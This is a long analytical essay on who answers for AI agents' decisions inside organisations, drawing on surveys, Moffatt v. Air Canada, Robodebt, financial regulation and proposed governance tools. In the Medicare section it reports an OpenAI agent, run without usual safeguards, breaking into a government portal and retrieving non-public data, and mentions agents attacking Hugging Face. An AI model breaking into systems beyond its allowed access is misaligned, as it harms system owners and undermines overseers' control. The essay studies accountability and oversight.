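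Being below the autonomy threshold also guarantees less than the paper claims. The paper describes a sharp transition, with a legitimate division of responsibility always available below the threshold and never above it. But low autonomy only allows people to have good foresight; it doesn't ensure that they do. Three people could each have foreseen an outcome with a probability of 0.2, for a total of 0.6, even if the agent did nothing its supervisor would not approve. The proof rules this out by assuming that the probabilities add up to at least 1.

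In the hospital example, the physician is the only human in the loop, and her share of the responsibility cannot exceed 1 − 0.175, or 82.5 per cent. At least 17.5 per cent must therefore go to the two AI models. This division is legitimate under the theorem, but no hospital manager can hold the models accountable for their share.

The theorem also assumes that each loop settles into a stable pattern, as Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge. A refund desk might not settle, because customers who learned that the agent paid for unreturned coats could tell their friends, and each weekend could bring more claims than the last.

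Tibebu and Shemtaga's computer experiments cannot resolve these problems. They generated 3,000 random groups of people and AI agents and found that responsibility went unassigned in every group above the threshold and in none below it. But they calculated the unassigned part with the formula 1 − |C_min| × (1 − Λ), which is positive exactly when Λ is above the threshold, 1 − 1/|C_min|, so the result would have been the same even if the cap on foresight were false. The experiments could reveal a coding error, and Tibebu and Shemtaga say that they check only the model's internal consistency. A more demanding simulation would let the agents act, measure how well each member foresaw the outcome, and check whether anyone exceeded the cap.

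One of their corollaries is useful even without the theorem. If an organisation designates a human overseer so that someone is always responsible, but the overseer has no effect on the outcome, the arrangement violates attributability. It would not if the overseer could stop or redirect the agent. Jaques objects on similar grounds to holding the team lead accountable for an agent she can't change.

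### Answering for what nobody foresaw

Matthias and the theorem both make responsibility depend on foresight. In Jaques's hierarchy, managers answer for results because of their role and their control over the conditions of the work. When clerks ran the refund desk, the team lead did not know in advance which of them would refund an unreturned coat, but the head of customer service could still ask her about it afterwards.

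The team lead was accountable for those refunds even when no clerk was at fault. If a dishonest customer fooled a clerk who had followed every instruction, the team lead still answered for the loss. Matthias might reply that a clerk made each refund and could take the blame for it, whereas an agent leaves no clerk to blame, but the team lead's accountability never depended on finding a guilty clerk.

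Accountability in a hierarchy also does not divide into shares that add up to 1. The team lead and the head of customer service each answered in full for the same clerk's refund, and neither could reduce her accountability by pointing at the other. A court can likewise hold each of several defendants fully liable for a harm that it cannot divide between them. Tibebu and Shemtaga cite this in support of completeness, although two such defendants would have shares adding up to 2.

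*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) argues that communities assign responsibility to solve practical problems, rather than discovering it as a fact about people. This is a reason to think that foresight need not settle whether anyone is responsible. The paper's example is maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and have it sold to pay a claim. A ship cannot foresee a collision, but the law treats it as a defendant because it is within reach, while its owners may be abroad or hidden behind shell companies.

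Leibo and colleagues propose similar treatment for AI agents that have no identifiable owner. The retailer does not need to go that far, because it has managers it can ask. But their example also shows that an assignment only works if it provides something useful. Arresting a ship helps the injured party because the ship is worth money, while the retailer gains nothing comparable by assigning the refund agent to a team lead who can't change it.

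### Accountability without control

A defender of Matthias can therefore accept that a company may hold a manager accountable for what she didn't foresee, but still object that this is unfair or meaningless if she had no control. The objection is correct in the case of the team lead, who could not have prevented the coat refunds.

Her lack of control, however, comes from how the retailer divided the powers over the agent, whereas Matthias attributes the gap to the nature of learning machines. The same agent would leave a much smaller gap if one manager could limit its payments, change its instructions and switch it off. That manager could not predict each refund, just as the team lead could not predict each clerk's decisions, but she would control how many refunds the agent decided, how large they were and what information it had.

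Donna Wilczek, chief product and technology officer at the software company Basware, similarly told ITPro that "accountability follows ownership of the process, not proximity to the mistake." In her view, an executive who approves an agent's role is responsible for that design, while an employee who reviews one exception is responsible only for the decision they can really make.

The case is harder when a manager has all these powers, uses them sensibly, and the agent still does something nobody expected. Suppose the head of customer service controls the agent and tests it on 10,000 past requests before it goes live, and it decides all of them correctly. If future requests resemble the past ones, she can be about 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 0.03 per cent. At 5,000 requests a day, that still allows for up to 1.5 wrong decisions a day on average.

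When one of these is discovered, the chief operating officer can ask what happened. The head of customer service can describe the test, explain why it missed the error, and say what she has changed. The chief operating officer may decide that she did everything a sensible manager would have done, and impose no penalty. Matthias would find a responsibility gap here, since nobody deserves blame. But there is still accountability, because a person with the necessary powers had to explain the decision to someone who could have taken action if the explanation had been poor.

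A manager remains accountable only as long as their superior is willing to reject the explanation that nobody could have foreseen a failure. If the superior always accepts it, managers have little reason to test anything. If the superior never does, managers are blamed for bad luck and may hide failures or refuse to use agents at all. Thompson saw a related danger in politics, where a leader who publicly takes responsibility can end the inquiry without suffering any consequence or revealing what anyone else did.

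An explanation after the event may be enough for a $180 refund, but it is a poor substitute for foresight if an agent could cause harm that nobody can undo. The manager then needs to explain why she let the agent act when she could not predict what it would do. She can be accountable for that decision even if she could not have foreseen the harm itself.

### Whom people in companies would hold accountable

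People in companies disagree about who should answer for an agent's mistakes. The best-known evidence comes from *The Adaptive Advantage*, a study by the Wharton School and the market research firm GBK Collective. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *2026 AI Adoption Report* (2026), they published it on 13 October 2026 as the fourth in an annual series and the first to compare leaders' views with those of entry- and mid-level employees. Business Wire's *Strong ROI for AI Nearly 3X More Common When Companies Measure Growth* (2026) reports a sample of 1,416 leaders and employees of US enterprises.

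The researchers asked who was responsible when an AI agent made a consequential error. Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* reports the answers in round numbers:

| Who is responsible | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| The employee using the agent | About a quarter |
| That employee's manager | About a quarter |
| The company's risk team | About a quarter |
| The AI vendor | About 10% |
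| Unsure | About 10% |

Entrepreneur describes the respondents as more than 1,000 business leaders, from managers to founders, so the question may have gone only to part of the sample. The Vietnamese newspaper Báo Hà Tĩnh, relaying Bloomberg's coverage, describes the employee as the one who deployed the agent. The difference matters because an employee who deployed an agent could probably have set it up differently, while one who only uses it may be as powerless as the retailer's team lead.

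The even split is less alarming than it looks. The respondents work for different companies, and each company might have a clear rule of its own. In a managerial hierarchy, the employee and the manager can also both answer for the same mistake. People who hold both responsible will still give different answers if a survey makes them choose one.

The quarter who chose the risk team are more worrying from Jaques's point of view. A risk team usually advises other departments and checks their work. Unless it can also change or stop the agent, making it answer for the agent's decisions would repeat the team lead's problem. According to Báo Hà Tĩnh, Jeremy Korst, one of the study's leaders, told Bloomberg that when he asked senior executives who was accountable, they most often said they had not thought about it.

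For most of these companies, the question may not yet be pressing. Báo Hà Tĩnh reports that 48 per cent of the managers surveyed let AI do work but required a person to approve it first, and another 35 per cent used it only for suggestions or drafts. The other 17 per cent let agents act autonomously, with monitoring or spot checks.

The software company Workato commissioned a survey of 1,001 IT executives, all at vice-president level or above in US organisations with more than 1,000 employees. According to UAI Notícias' *Executivos de TI esperam responder por falhas de agentes de IA* (2026), three in four expected the company to hold IT leaders responsible if an AI agent broke internal policy, exposed data or harmed a customer. Fewer than half as many expected it to blame the vendor. Nearly a quarter thought they would have to resign or step aside after a serious public incident.

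Yet six in ten agreed that IT had never formally approved most of the agents in use, and about as many said their own teams knew less about how these agents worked than employees elsewhere in the company did. Business units and individual employees had deployed about a third of the agents without IT's supervision. These executives expect to be accountable for decisions made by agents they did not choose. Workato sells software for controlling such agents, so it benefits from alarm about them. The survey also records what executives expect, not what has happened to them.

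ITPro's *How the rise of the AI ‘agent boss’ is reshaping accountability* cites a 2025 survey by the software company Asana, in which a third of 2,025 knowledge workers in the US and the UK did not know whom to contact about a problem with AI.

Managers can also push accountability away from themselves. Emma Wiles, who led the experiment on AI "employees", believes managers did not think it was their job to catch these employees' errors. In Infobae's *Apenas empezamos a comprender los riesgos del uso de la IA* (2026), she suggests that they could blame the technical team or the executives who had brought in the AI employees. This is her interpretation, as the experiment did not measure managers' reasons. One manager quoted in SUCCESS's *Why Treating AI Like an Employee Backfires at Work* (2026) spoke of an agent called Kevin as if it were a junior colleague: "Kevin made a mistake. Why did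 Kevin make a mistake?" Focusing on why the agent made a mistake may delay asking who set it up.

### False refund emails to 18,000 customers

According to Entrepreneur, an employee of a major US retailer used AI to automate emails to customers. A mistake in the instructions led the system to send false refund and cancellation messages to more than 18,000 people in under six hours, and thousands of them contacted customer service. Leeron Walter, a vice-president at Teramind, told Bloomberg about a similar case at an electronics company, where a marketing employee's faulty prompt put a flagship device on sale at 85 per cent off. More than 700 customers ordered it before the company corrected the price three hours later.

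Walter is the only source for both stories, and Teramind sells software for monitoring employees. The stories are hard to check because neither Entrepreneur nor Báo Hà Tĩnh names the companies. They are plausible, but weaker evidence than the Replit database deletion, which the company's chief executive acknowledged.

If the email story is accurate, one employee wrote faulty instructions and the system sent out messages because of them, so there is no responsibility gap and not much of a problem of many hands. It would be natural to hold that employee responsible, as about a quarter of Wharton's respondents might. But the mistake became so large because of a decision to let the system email thousands of customers on one person's instructions before anyone had seen the results from the first hundred. A superior who asked only about the wording would miss that decision. The employee's manager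 should be able to say who made it or, if nobody did, why the emails could be sent without it.

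## When the organisation is liable but no manager answers

A customer who relied on one of those false refund emails could bring a claim against the retailer without knowing which manager had let the system send them. A court can usually decide whether the retailer owes the customer money without asking who inside the company should have prevented the loss.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling of this kind is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by the Civil Resolution Tribunal in the Canadian province of British Columbia. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight to Toronto. The site's chatbot told Moffatt that customers who had already travelled could still claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer was wrong, though it linked to a page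 with the correct rule, which excluded claims made after the trip. Moffatt booked two flights at full price, applied within a week of the first booking, and spent months trying to get a partial refund.

Air Canada argued, without giving a reason, that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including its chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". In his view, the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it.

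Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it had been careless, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Rivers accepted all of this and saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a company's website against another. Moffatt had paid C$1,630.36 for flights that should have cost C$979.48, so Rivers awarded the difference of C$650.88. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to C$812.02.

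Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care, but he did not need to name a careless employee, and he didn't. Somebody at the airline evidently could correct the chatbot, because in February 2023 a representative admitted to Moffatt that its words were misleading and said that Air Canada had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. Rivers did not establish who had approved the chatbot's answers or whether that person ever had to explain them to a superior, and $812 is too small a sum to make most companies find out.

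Later cases have extended the question of liability to other companies, but not to their managers. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant claims that Workday's software discriminated against him while screening applicants for the many employers that use it. A federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that Workday could legally count as those employers' agent, and in May 2025 she allowed the age-discrimination claim to go ahead for a large group of older applicants. She has not decided whether the software discriminates. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, another judge in California granted a preliminary order in March 2026 against Perplexity's shopping agent, which entered customers' Amazon accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. Perplexity appealed. Both disputes concern what a company owes to someone outside it.

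*Moffatt* suggests that the retailer would have trouble disowning a refund its agent had promised, although it is a small-claims decision and does not bind other courts. The customer could then collect the refund while the team lead, the platform team and the head of customer service still disagreed about whose mistake it was.

### How Robodebt worked

Australia's Robodebt scheme was an earlier case of automated decisions inside a hierarchy, and a public inquiry later examined nearly every level of that hierarchy. The government used the scheme to recover welfare payments it believed people had received in error. According to The New Daily (2023), the government issued debt notices through income averaging, which compared the incomes people had reported with tax office data.

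The method fails for anyone whose income varies. Suppose a student earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. She has earned $26,000 over 26 fortnights, an average of $1,000. The system applies that average to every fortnight, including those in which she truthfully reported no income, and calculates that she was overpaid. She then has to prove otherwise, perhaps with payslips several years old.

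Officials had looked into about 20,000 such discrepancies a year before automation, and afterwards could start looking into about that many in a week. As with the retailer's clerks, the slowness of human work had limited the damage a bad method could do. The New Daily reports that the government wrongfully recovered more than 750 million Australian dollars from 381,000 people.

The government's liability was plain well before anyone had established which officials were at fault. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019, and the government settled a class action for $1.2 billion in 2020. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024), the government also reduced to zero every debt raised wholly or partly through averaging, and Scott Morrison, by then prime minister, apologised in June 2020. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a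 further $475 million.

### What each level knew

A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, began work in August 2022. Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, led it and heard 115 witnesses. Her July 2023 report lets readers trace the scheme up the hierarchy.

| Level | What people there knew | What they could do | What happened to them |
|---|---|---|---|
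| Compliance officers | Averaging was producing debts that people did not owe | Warn their superiors | Some did, and the scheme continued |
| Lawyers at the Department of Social Services | Averaging did not fit the legislation, as they advised in 2014 | Advise | The proposal went ahead |
| Kathryn Campbell, head of the Department of Human Services | The proposal to Cabinet was misleading about averaging | Correct the proposal, or stop the scheme later | Holmes criticised her in 2023, and an inquiry found misconduct in 2024 |
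| Scott Morrison, social services minister in 2015 | Officials had told him the plan might need new legislation | Ask why that advice had changed, or withhold the proposal | Holmes criticised him, and he rejected her findings |
| Later ministers | Public complaints, and in some cases much more | Demand legal advice, or end the scheme | Holmes criticised most of them |

People near the bottom saw the harm but could not stop it, and those near the top who could have did not ask enough questions. Holmes found that Morrison had "failed to meet his ministerial responsibility" because he did not ask obvious questions about whether the scheme was legal, according to The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’*. She accused another minister, Alan Tudge, of using a "reprehensible" media strategy to counter criticism of the scheme when he knew about its failures. The Goulburn Post quotes her view that a third,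 Christian Porter, should at least have told his department to show him any legal advice it had.

Robodebt had a line of accountability at every level, so it was not an accountability gap in the strict sense. Campbell had the power to halt the scheme and answered to ministers, who each answered to the prime minister and to Parliament. But the people entitled to demand an explanation also wanted the promised savings. The technology was not hard to understand either, since the student's case takes a minute to work out by hand. An organisation can therefore give every automated decision an accountable manager and still fail if that manager's superior does not want to hear bad news.

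The scheme also continued despite many small defeats. In March 2017, members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals began overturning individual debts because an average could not prove what someone had earned in a particular fortnight. The department accepted these decisions without appealing and kept using the method against everyone else. Air Canada could likewise have kept using its chatbot without correcting it, paying $812 for each case it lost, although it told Moffatt that it would fix the error.

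### Who answered for Robodebt

Holmes put her recommendations for legal action against individuals in a sealed chapter, so the public could not see whom she had referred or why. According to JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023), she also wrote that there appeared to be elements of misfeasance in public office, the legal wrong an official commits by knowingly misusing public power.

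Many of those involved had changed jobs or left by then. Holmes recommended amending the law to make clear that the public service commissioner could investigate former heads of agencies, the Goulburn Post reports. In September 2024 the commissioner announced that 12 current and former officials had broken the public service's code of conduct 97 times between them. He named two of them, Campbell and her successor, Renée Leon, but he could not demote or fine people who had already left. The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate the six people Holmes had referred to it. It reversed that decision in February 2025, after its inspector criticised how the commission had reached it.

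The public service commissioner's findings came nearly five years after the court ruling. They gave the victims a fuller explanation than the settlement had, but too late to influence anyone's decisions while the scheme was running. The inquiry also cost far more than a company would spend investigating a faulty refund agent.

### The agent in the Medicare portal

In June 2026, an agent made by OpenAI accessed non-public files on a website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the most detailed chronology, based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

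OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then broke into Medicare's statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records.

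| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach internally |
| 1 September | Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, meets Australia's deputy prime minister |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff notice the email |
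| 15 September | They confirm that the weakness is real |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |
| 6 October | OpenAI's chief strategy officer appears before a parliamentary inquiry |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing old training runs after its agents' attack on Hugging Face, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. For almost eight weeks, nobody at the company seems to have known what the agent had done.

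People were responsible for the next four weeks, when OpenAI knew about the breach but did not tell the Australian government. Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, a Romanian report based on Guardian Australia, says the subject did not come up when Altman met the deputy prime minister. The eventual warning was a five-paragraph email to an inbox that staff checked once a day. OpenAI's legal and security teams had drafted parts of it with AI, although people checked the final version.

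Altman declined to appear at the October hearing and sent Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer. Kwon apologised and called the response "not good enough". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to those affected. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that, when asked why the company had not gone straight to ministers, Kwon said "people were thinking about this as a technical situation" and so had wanted to contact other technical staff.

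He did not say who these people were. The public doesn't know who allowed the agent to run without the usual safeguards, who decided to wait in August, or who chose the inbox. Companies rarely publish disciplinary matters, so some of these people may have had to explain themselves to Altman or the board. Kwon answered to parliament for OpenAI as a whole, so Australians learned what had happened and what would change. He said OpenAI now monitors its training runs in real time and had reported a more recent breach to the New South Wales government within 48 hours. Outsiders still can't tell whether a superior questioned any manager who had the power to prevent the June breach.

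Legal liability is unsettled too. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a reposted news story, says that the agent broke no current law and that OpenAI is unlikely to face consequences. But it reports that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, so they had not ruled one out. When reporters asked the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, he did not answer directly.

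That exchange took place on 10 November, when Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the breach. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes plans for an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report incidents quickly. The review also suggested a criminal offence of "failure to prevent", which would apply to a company that develops a model that does harm, if the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop it. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to parliament that companies have until now decided for themselves whether to notify anyone. The government plans to introduce its bill in 2027. As described so far, both the penalties and the offence target companies, so they could establish OpenAI's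 liability in a future case without requiring any of its managers to answer for what happened.

### Rules that place duties on people

Some regulators hold individual managers accountable as well as the company. Britain introduced the Senior Managers and Certification Regime for banks in 2016 and extended it to most other regulated financial firms by the end of 2019. After the financial crisis, a parliamentary commission had complained that senior bankers avoided responsibility by pointing to collective decisions and claiming ignorance.

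Under the regime, a firm needs a regulator's approval before it appoints someone to a senior management role, and it must give the regulator a statement of that person's responsibilities. Banks and the largest other firms must give a senior manager overall responsibility for each of their activities, so a bank could not run its refund agent without a senior manager responsible for it. If the firm breaks a rule, the regulator can act against the senior manager responsible for that part of the business, but only if it can show that she did not take the steps a person in her position could reasonably have taken. It can fine her, censure her publicly, or restrict or end her career in the industry.

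A manager can be held responsible even when an outside supplier runs the technology, as happened at TSB, a British bank. In 2018 TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new platform, which a sister company had built and operated. After the move, many customers could not use their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. The following year the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620 because he had not done enough to make sure that the supplier was ready. Checking on the supplier was his job, so its failure did not excuse him. A bank executive whose department ran on a vendor's AI model could expect similar treatment.

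Article 26 of the European Union's AI Act applies to organisations that use AI systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess claims for public benefits. These organisations must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them in the work. The duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

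Because the Act requires the overseer to have authority, an employer that put a powerless team lead in charge of a high-risk system would break the rule. But the Act does not make the overseer answer for the system's results. The organisation answers to a national regulator and risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. An overseer who neglects the work faces only the consequences her employer chooses.

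The scope is also narrow. A shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk. Robodebt's purpose would count, because the Act covers public authorities that use AI to reclaim benefits. Its method might still exclude it, because the Act is not meant for systems that only carry out rules written by people, and averaging a year's income is such a rule.

Singapore relies mostly on guidance. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which a government agency published in January 2026, asks organisations to make people meaningfully accountable for their agents and divide the duties among senior decision-makers, technical teams and users. The framework is voluntary, so these people answer only to their own organisation. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, expects more of the firms it supervises. Its *Guidelines on Individual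 Accountability and Conduct*, in force since 2021, tell firms to identify the senior managers responsible for core functions and hold them to account. In November 2025 the Authority proposed further guidelines that would make boards and senior managers responsible for overseeing the risks of AI, including AI agents.

| Rule | Who must answer | To whom | Possible sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK senior managers regime | The senior manager responsible for the activity | The financial regulators | A personal fine, public censure or a ban |
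| Article 26 of the EU AI Act | The organisation, which must assign competent overseers | A national regulator | A fine on the organisation |
| Singapore's agentic AI framework | Whoever the organisation chooses | The organisation | None under the framework |
| Monetary Authority of Singapore's 2021 guidelines | Senior managers responsible for core functions | Their firm, which the Authority supervises | No direct penalty, though the Authority can count a breach against the firm and has separate powers to ban unfit people |

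Only the British regime combines a named person, an outside body that can call on them to explain, and a penalty that falls on them. It covers only finance, and a British shop that lets an agent refund customers has no comparable duty to name a manager as responsible for the agent's decisions.

### Scapegoats and excessive caution

Critics of personal accountability fear that it gives companies someone convenient to blame. If a regulator requires a company to name a responsible person, the company may choose the least powerful person the regulator will accept. The law would then require what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Abarca's fine raises this suspicion because such a large failure at the bank had many contributors, and he was the only senior manager the regulators fined for it.

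But the regulator fined him over checks that he had the position and power to carry out, not merely because the platform failed on his watch. The "reasonable steps" test should protect a manager without such power, since nobody can reasonably expect her to take steps that are not open to her. A company that named someone like the retailer's team lead as the responsible manager would also draw its regulator's attention to the superiors who had left her without control. The protection is much weaker in companies that no such regulator supervises, where a named owner has to rely on her employer's sense of fairness.

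Robodebt also suggests that examining individuals' conduct can protect them. Holmes assessed each minister separately and, according to The Daily Aus, concluded that one, Marise Payne, could not reasonably have been expected to know about the legal concerns. An apology on behalf of the whole government could not have made that distinction. Compliance officers who had warned their superiors also benefited, because the inquiry recorded their warnings.

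Excessive caution is harder to assess. A manager who could lose her career over an agent's mistakes, but would gain little from its successes, may refuse to use one even if it would make fewer errors than her clerks. British legislators took this worry seriously. The original law would have presumed senior managers guilty unless they proved they had taken reasonable steps, but Parliament replaced it before it took effect. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, most firms said the regime had improved behaviour, but they had an obvious reason to tell their regulator so. Nobody has compared how similar companies use AI agents with and without personal penalties for their managers.

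Fear of a penalty can also delay a warning. OpenAI waited for more facts even though nobody at the company faced a personal fine for the breach. An executive facing such a fine would have had another reason to keep quiet until she was sure, and perhaps afterwards too. Australia's planned rules partly allow for this by offering companies that report promptly some protection from penalties, according to HeadTopics. Managers would need similar protection if the rules ever applied to them personally. Fining a manager for concealing an incident, or for failing to set up ways to detect it, would put less pressure on them to stay silent than fining them for the incident itself.

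## Ways to give an agent's decisions an accountable owner

A retailer can make a manager responsible for its AI agent's decisions even if no regulator requires it, and can give her the powers that Jaques thought a manager needed. Researchers and consultants have proposed several ways to do this. They address different gaps in accountability, and there is very little evidence from working companies on any of them.

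### An owner with the power to stop the agent

The simplest remedy is a register that lists every agent in the company. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes a version in which each agent has a named owner, who states its purpose in one line. The agent gets only the permissions it needs for that purpose, and it shuts down on its expiry date unless somebody extends its term. The paper compares this to a power of attorney, a written document that gives a named person limited control and that the giver can revoke. It argues that companies now hand control to agents without any of these protections.

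The expiry date matters because an agent keeps running after the person who set it up changes jobs. The paper cites a 2026 survey in which 82 per cent of organisations had found agents that nobody had approved, and only one in five had a process for retiring agents. The paper treats these figures as rough because the survey was done for a company that sells control tools.

Naming an agent's owner in a register doesn't give that person the power to stop a refund. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes a technical way to provide that power. The owner issues the agent a signed digital credential that lists its permissions and when they expire, and can cancel it early if the agent misbehaves. If the retailer's payment system accepted only agents with a valid credential, the team lead could stop the refunds herself instead of filing a request with the platform team. The credential would show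 that she had granted the authority, but not that she was entitled to grant it or that anyone would ask her about the results.

Naming an owner can also leave someone with the blame for the agent's decisions but no power over them. To check for this, the retailer could ask the team lead to suspend the agent on a normal working day without anyone's permission. If she can't, or if her manager would reverse the decision within the hour because customers were waiting, she does not yet own the agent in practice.

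Companies disagree about who should be responsible for an agent's actions. In a survey reported by Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026), 28 per cent of organisations assigned responsibility for an agent's unintended action to security or IT, 25 per cent to development or engineering, and 18 per cent to business or product owners. Another 15 per cent were unsure. An owner needs to be able to recognise a wrong decision and stop the agent. An engineer can often stop it but may not know which refunds are wrong, while a business manager who does know may be unable to stop it.

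Real ownership limits the platform team, which can no longer change the agent without the owner's agreement. The expiry date is also risky, because a forgotten renewal could stop every refund on the busiest day of the year.

### Answering for a batch of decisions

Even an owner who can switch the agent off cannot read 5,000 decisions a day. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that approval becomes a ritual at such volumes. They say this leaves an organisation three options, each with drawbacks.

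Reviewing every decision can slow the agent to the speed of its reviewers. With one reviewer, the retailer would process 97 refunds a day. Someone would understand each refund, but the retailer would lose most of the benefit it bought the agent for.

The organisation can make someone answer for a whole batch of decisions, or for the system, instead of for single decisions. The team lead would then have to explain how many of Tuesday's refunds were wrong, how she knows, and what she did about it, which she can do without having read them all. Romanchuk and Bondar say that this gives responsibility back to a person, but requires new roles and a willingness to accept aggregate risk. The team lead's manager has to agree in advance how many wrong refunds are tolerable. The retailer probably never wrote down such a number for its clerks, though it tolerated wrong refunds from them too.

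Alternatively, a company can grant the agent formal authority and accept liability for the consequences. Nobody then answers for individual decisions, so the company could compensate people for harm without examining what caused it. Romanchuk and Bondar concede that the legal and governance frameworks for this approach are largely undeveloped.

Batch ownership suits the refund desk best because most refunds are small and alike. It does less for a customer whose valid claim the agent has refused, since she wants an answer about her own case, not the error rate. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that people affected by an agent they did not appoint need notice, a way to contest the decision, and an institution that answers for it. A batch owner therefore also needs staff who can reopen any individual case. At four minutes a case, this is practical as long as only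 a small share of customers complain.

### Delegation contracts

A one-line register entry leaves open most of what an agent may do. In *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier*, Holmström (2026) proposes a fuller record called a delegation contract, an internal document that covers one agent in one workflow and has no legal force between parties. Holmström starts from the premise that AI models can do well at one task and badly at another that looks much the same, so success at the first is weak evidence for letting the agent do the second. The contract has six parts, which he illustrates with an agent that answers customers' billing questions.

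| Part of the contract | Entry for the billing agent |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Draft or send replies to standard billing inquiries |
| Permissions | Send a standard invoice-status reply, but never waive a fee or change payment terms |
| Evidence | Find the invoice record, the account status and an approved help article before replying |
| Escalation | Pass the case to a person if records conflict or the customer mentions hardship or fraud |
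| Autonomy | Act alone only when every check succeeds |
| Recertification | Seek fresh approval after a new model, new instructions, a policy change or an incident |

Holmström distinguishes three levels of autonomy. At the lowest level, the agent drafts and a person acts. At the middle level, which the billing agent has reached, the agent acts alone on narrow cases that meet fixed conditions. At the highest level, it completes a whole class of routine work without prior approval, though people still monitor it and can withdraw its authority. Each move up requires a new decision and new evidence, and the organisation can move the agent back down.

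The manager closest to the work owns the contract. Technical staff supply evidence about what the agent can do, risk and legal staff review the terms, and a senior business manager approves the level of autonomy before the agent can change records or write to customers. The contract also records who may suspend the agent and the largest loss the organisation will accept. In the coats case, staff drawing up the contract would have had to ask, before the agent went live, what evidence the agent needed before it paid and who had agreed to the total.

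Writing all this down in a contract makes clear who assigned the work and on what terms. It takes several departments' time at the start and again after every material change, so Holmström would not require a contract for casual use in which a person reviews the output. Where decisions are irreversible or heavily regulated, he considers a contract necessary but not enough.

His template has two weaknesses as an accountability tool. It requires up to four signatures for an agent that acts on its own, which could recreate the problem of many hands unless everyone knows which signatory answers for the results. And although it names an accountable manager, it has no line for the superior who will question her.

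Holmström's argument is conceptual, and his billing agent is an illustration. *Governing Delegated Authority in Agentic AI* (Buiting, 2026), a student thesis from the University of Groningen, comes closest to a trial. Buiting designed a similar record and compared it with practice at CGI, an IT consultancy. When the designer of a proposed four-agent system saw an early version, he added controls for review and for reversing changes, so such a record can help people notice what a plan leaves out. Six CGI consultants, too few to generalise from, rated the clarity of accountability for an agent's unapproved decisions at 2.8 out of 5 on average.

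Buiting also looked for the nine organisational functions that her scheme would need. CGI had six of them in part and lacked the three closest to the running agent: specifying its authority, monitoring how it used that authority, and approving it. CGI already employed consultants, operators and approvers who could have done this work, but had not made any of them accountable for it. Buiting did not test the record on a live agent, so nobody knows yet whether such contracts prevent losses.

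### Passing authority down a chain of agents

An agent can also hand work to other agents, which puts more steps between a manager and a decision. Suppose the refund agent asks a courier company's agent whether a coat came back, and the courier's agent pays a third company's agent to read the photograph of the parcel label. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, sets out how authority and accountability should pass along such a chain.

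An agent that delegates a smaller task may pass on only those of its permissions that the task needs, so the refund agent could let the courier's agent look up that one order but not issue a refund. If an agent starts to behave suspiciously, an automatic circuit breaker cancels the permissions along the whole chain.

Accountability passes back up the chain of delegation. The label-reading agent proves its work to the courier's agent, which checks it and sends the refund agent a signed statement. The refund agent checks that the courier's agent did this properly, but does not inspect the label reader directly. The courier's agent answers for everything it accepted and cannot excuse a mistake by blaming its subcontractor. If the retailer loses money, it claims from the courier under their contract, and the courier claims from the third company under theirs.

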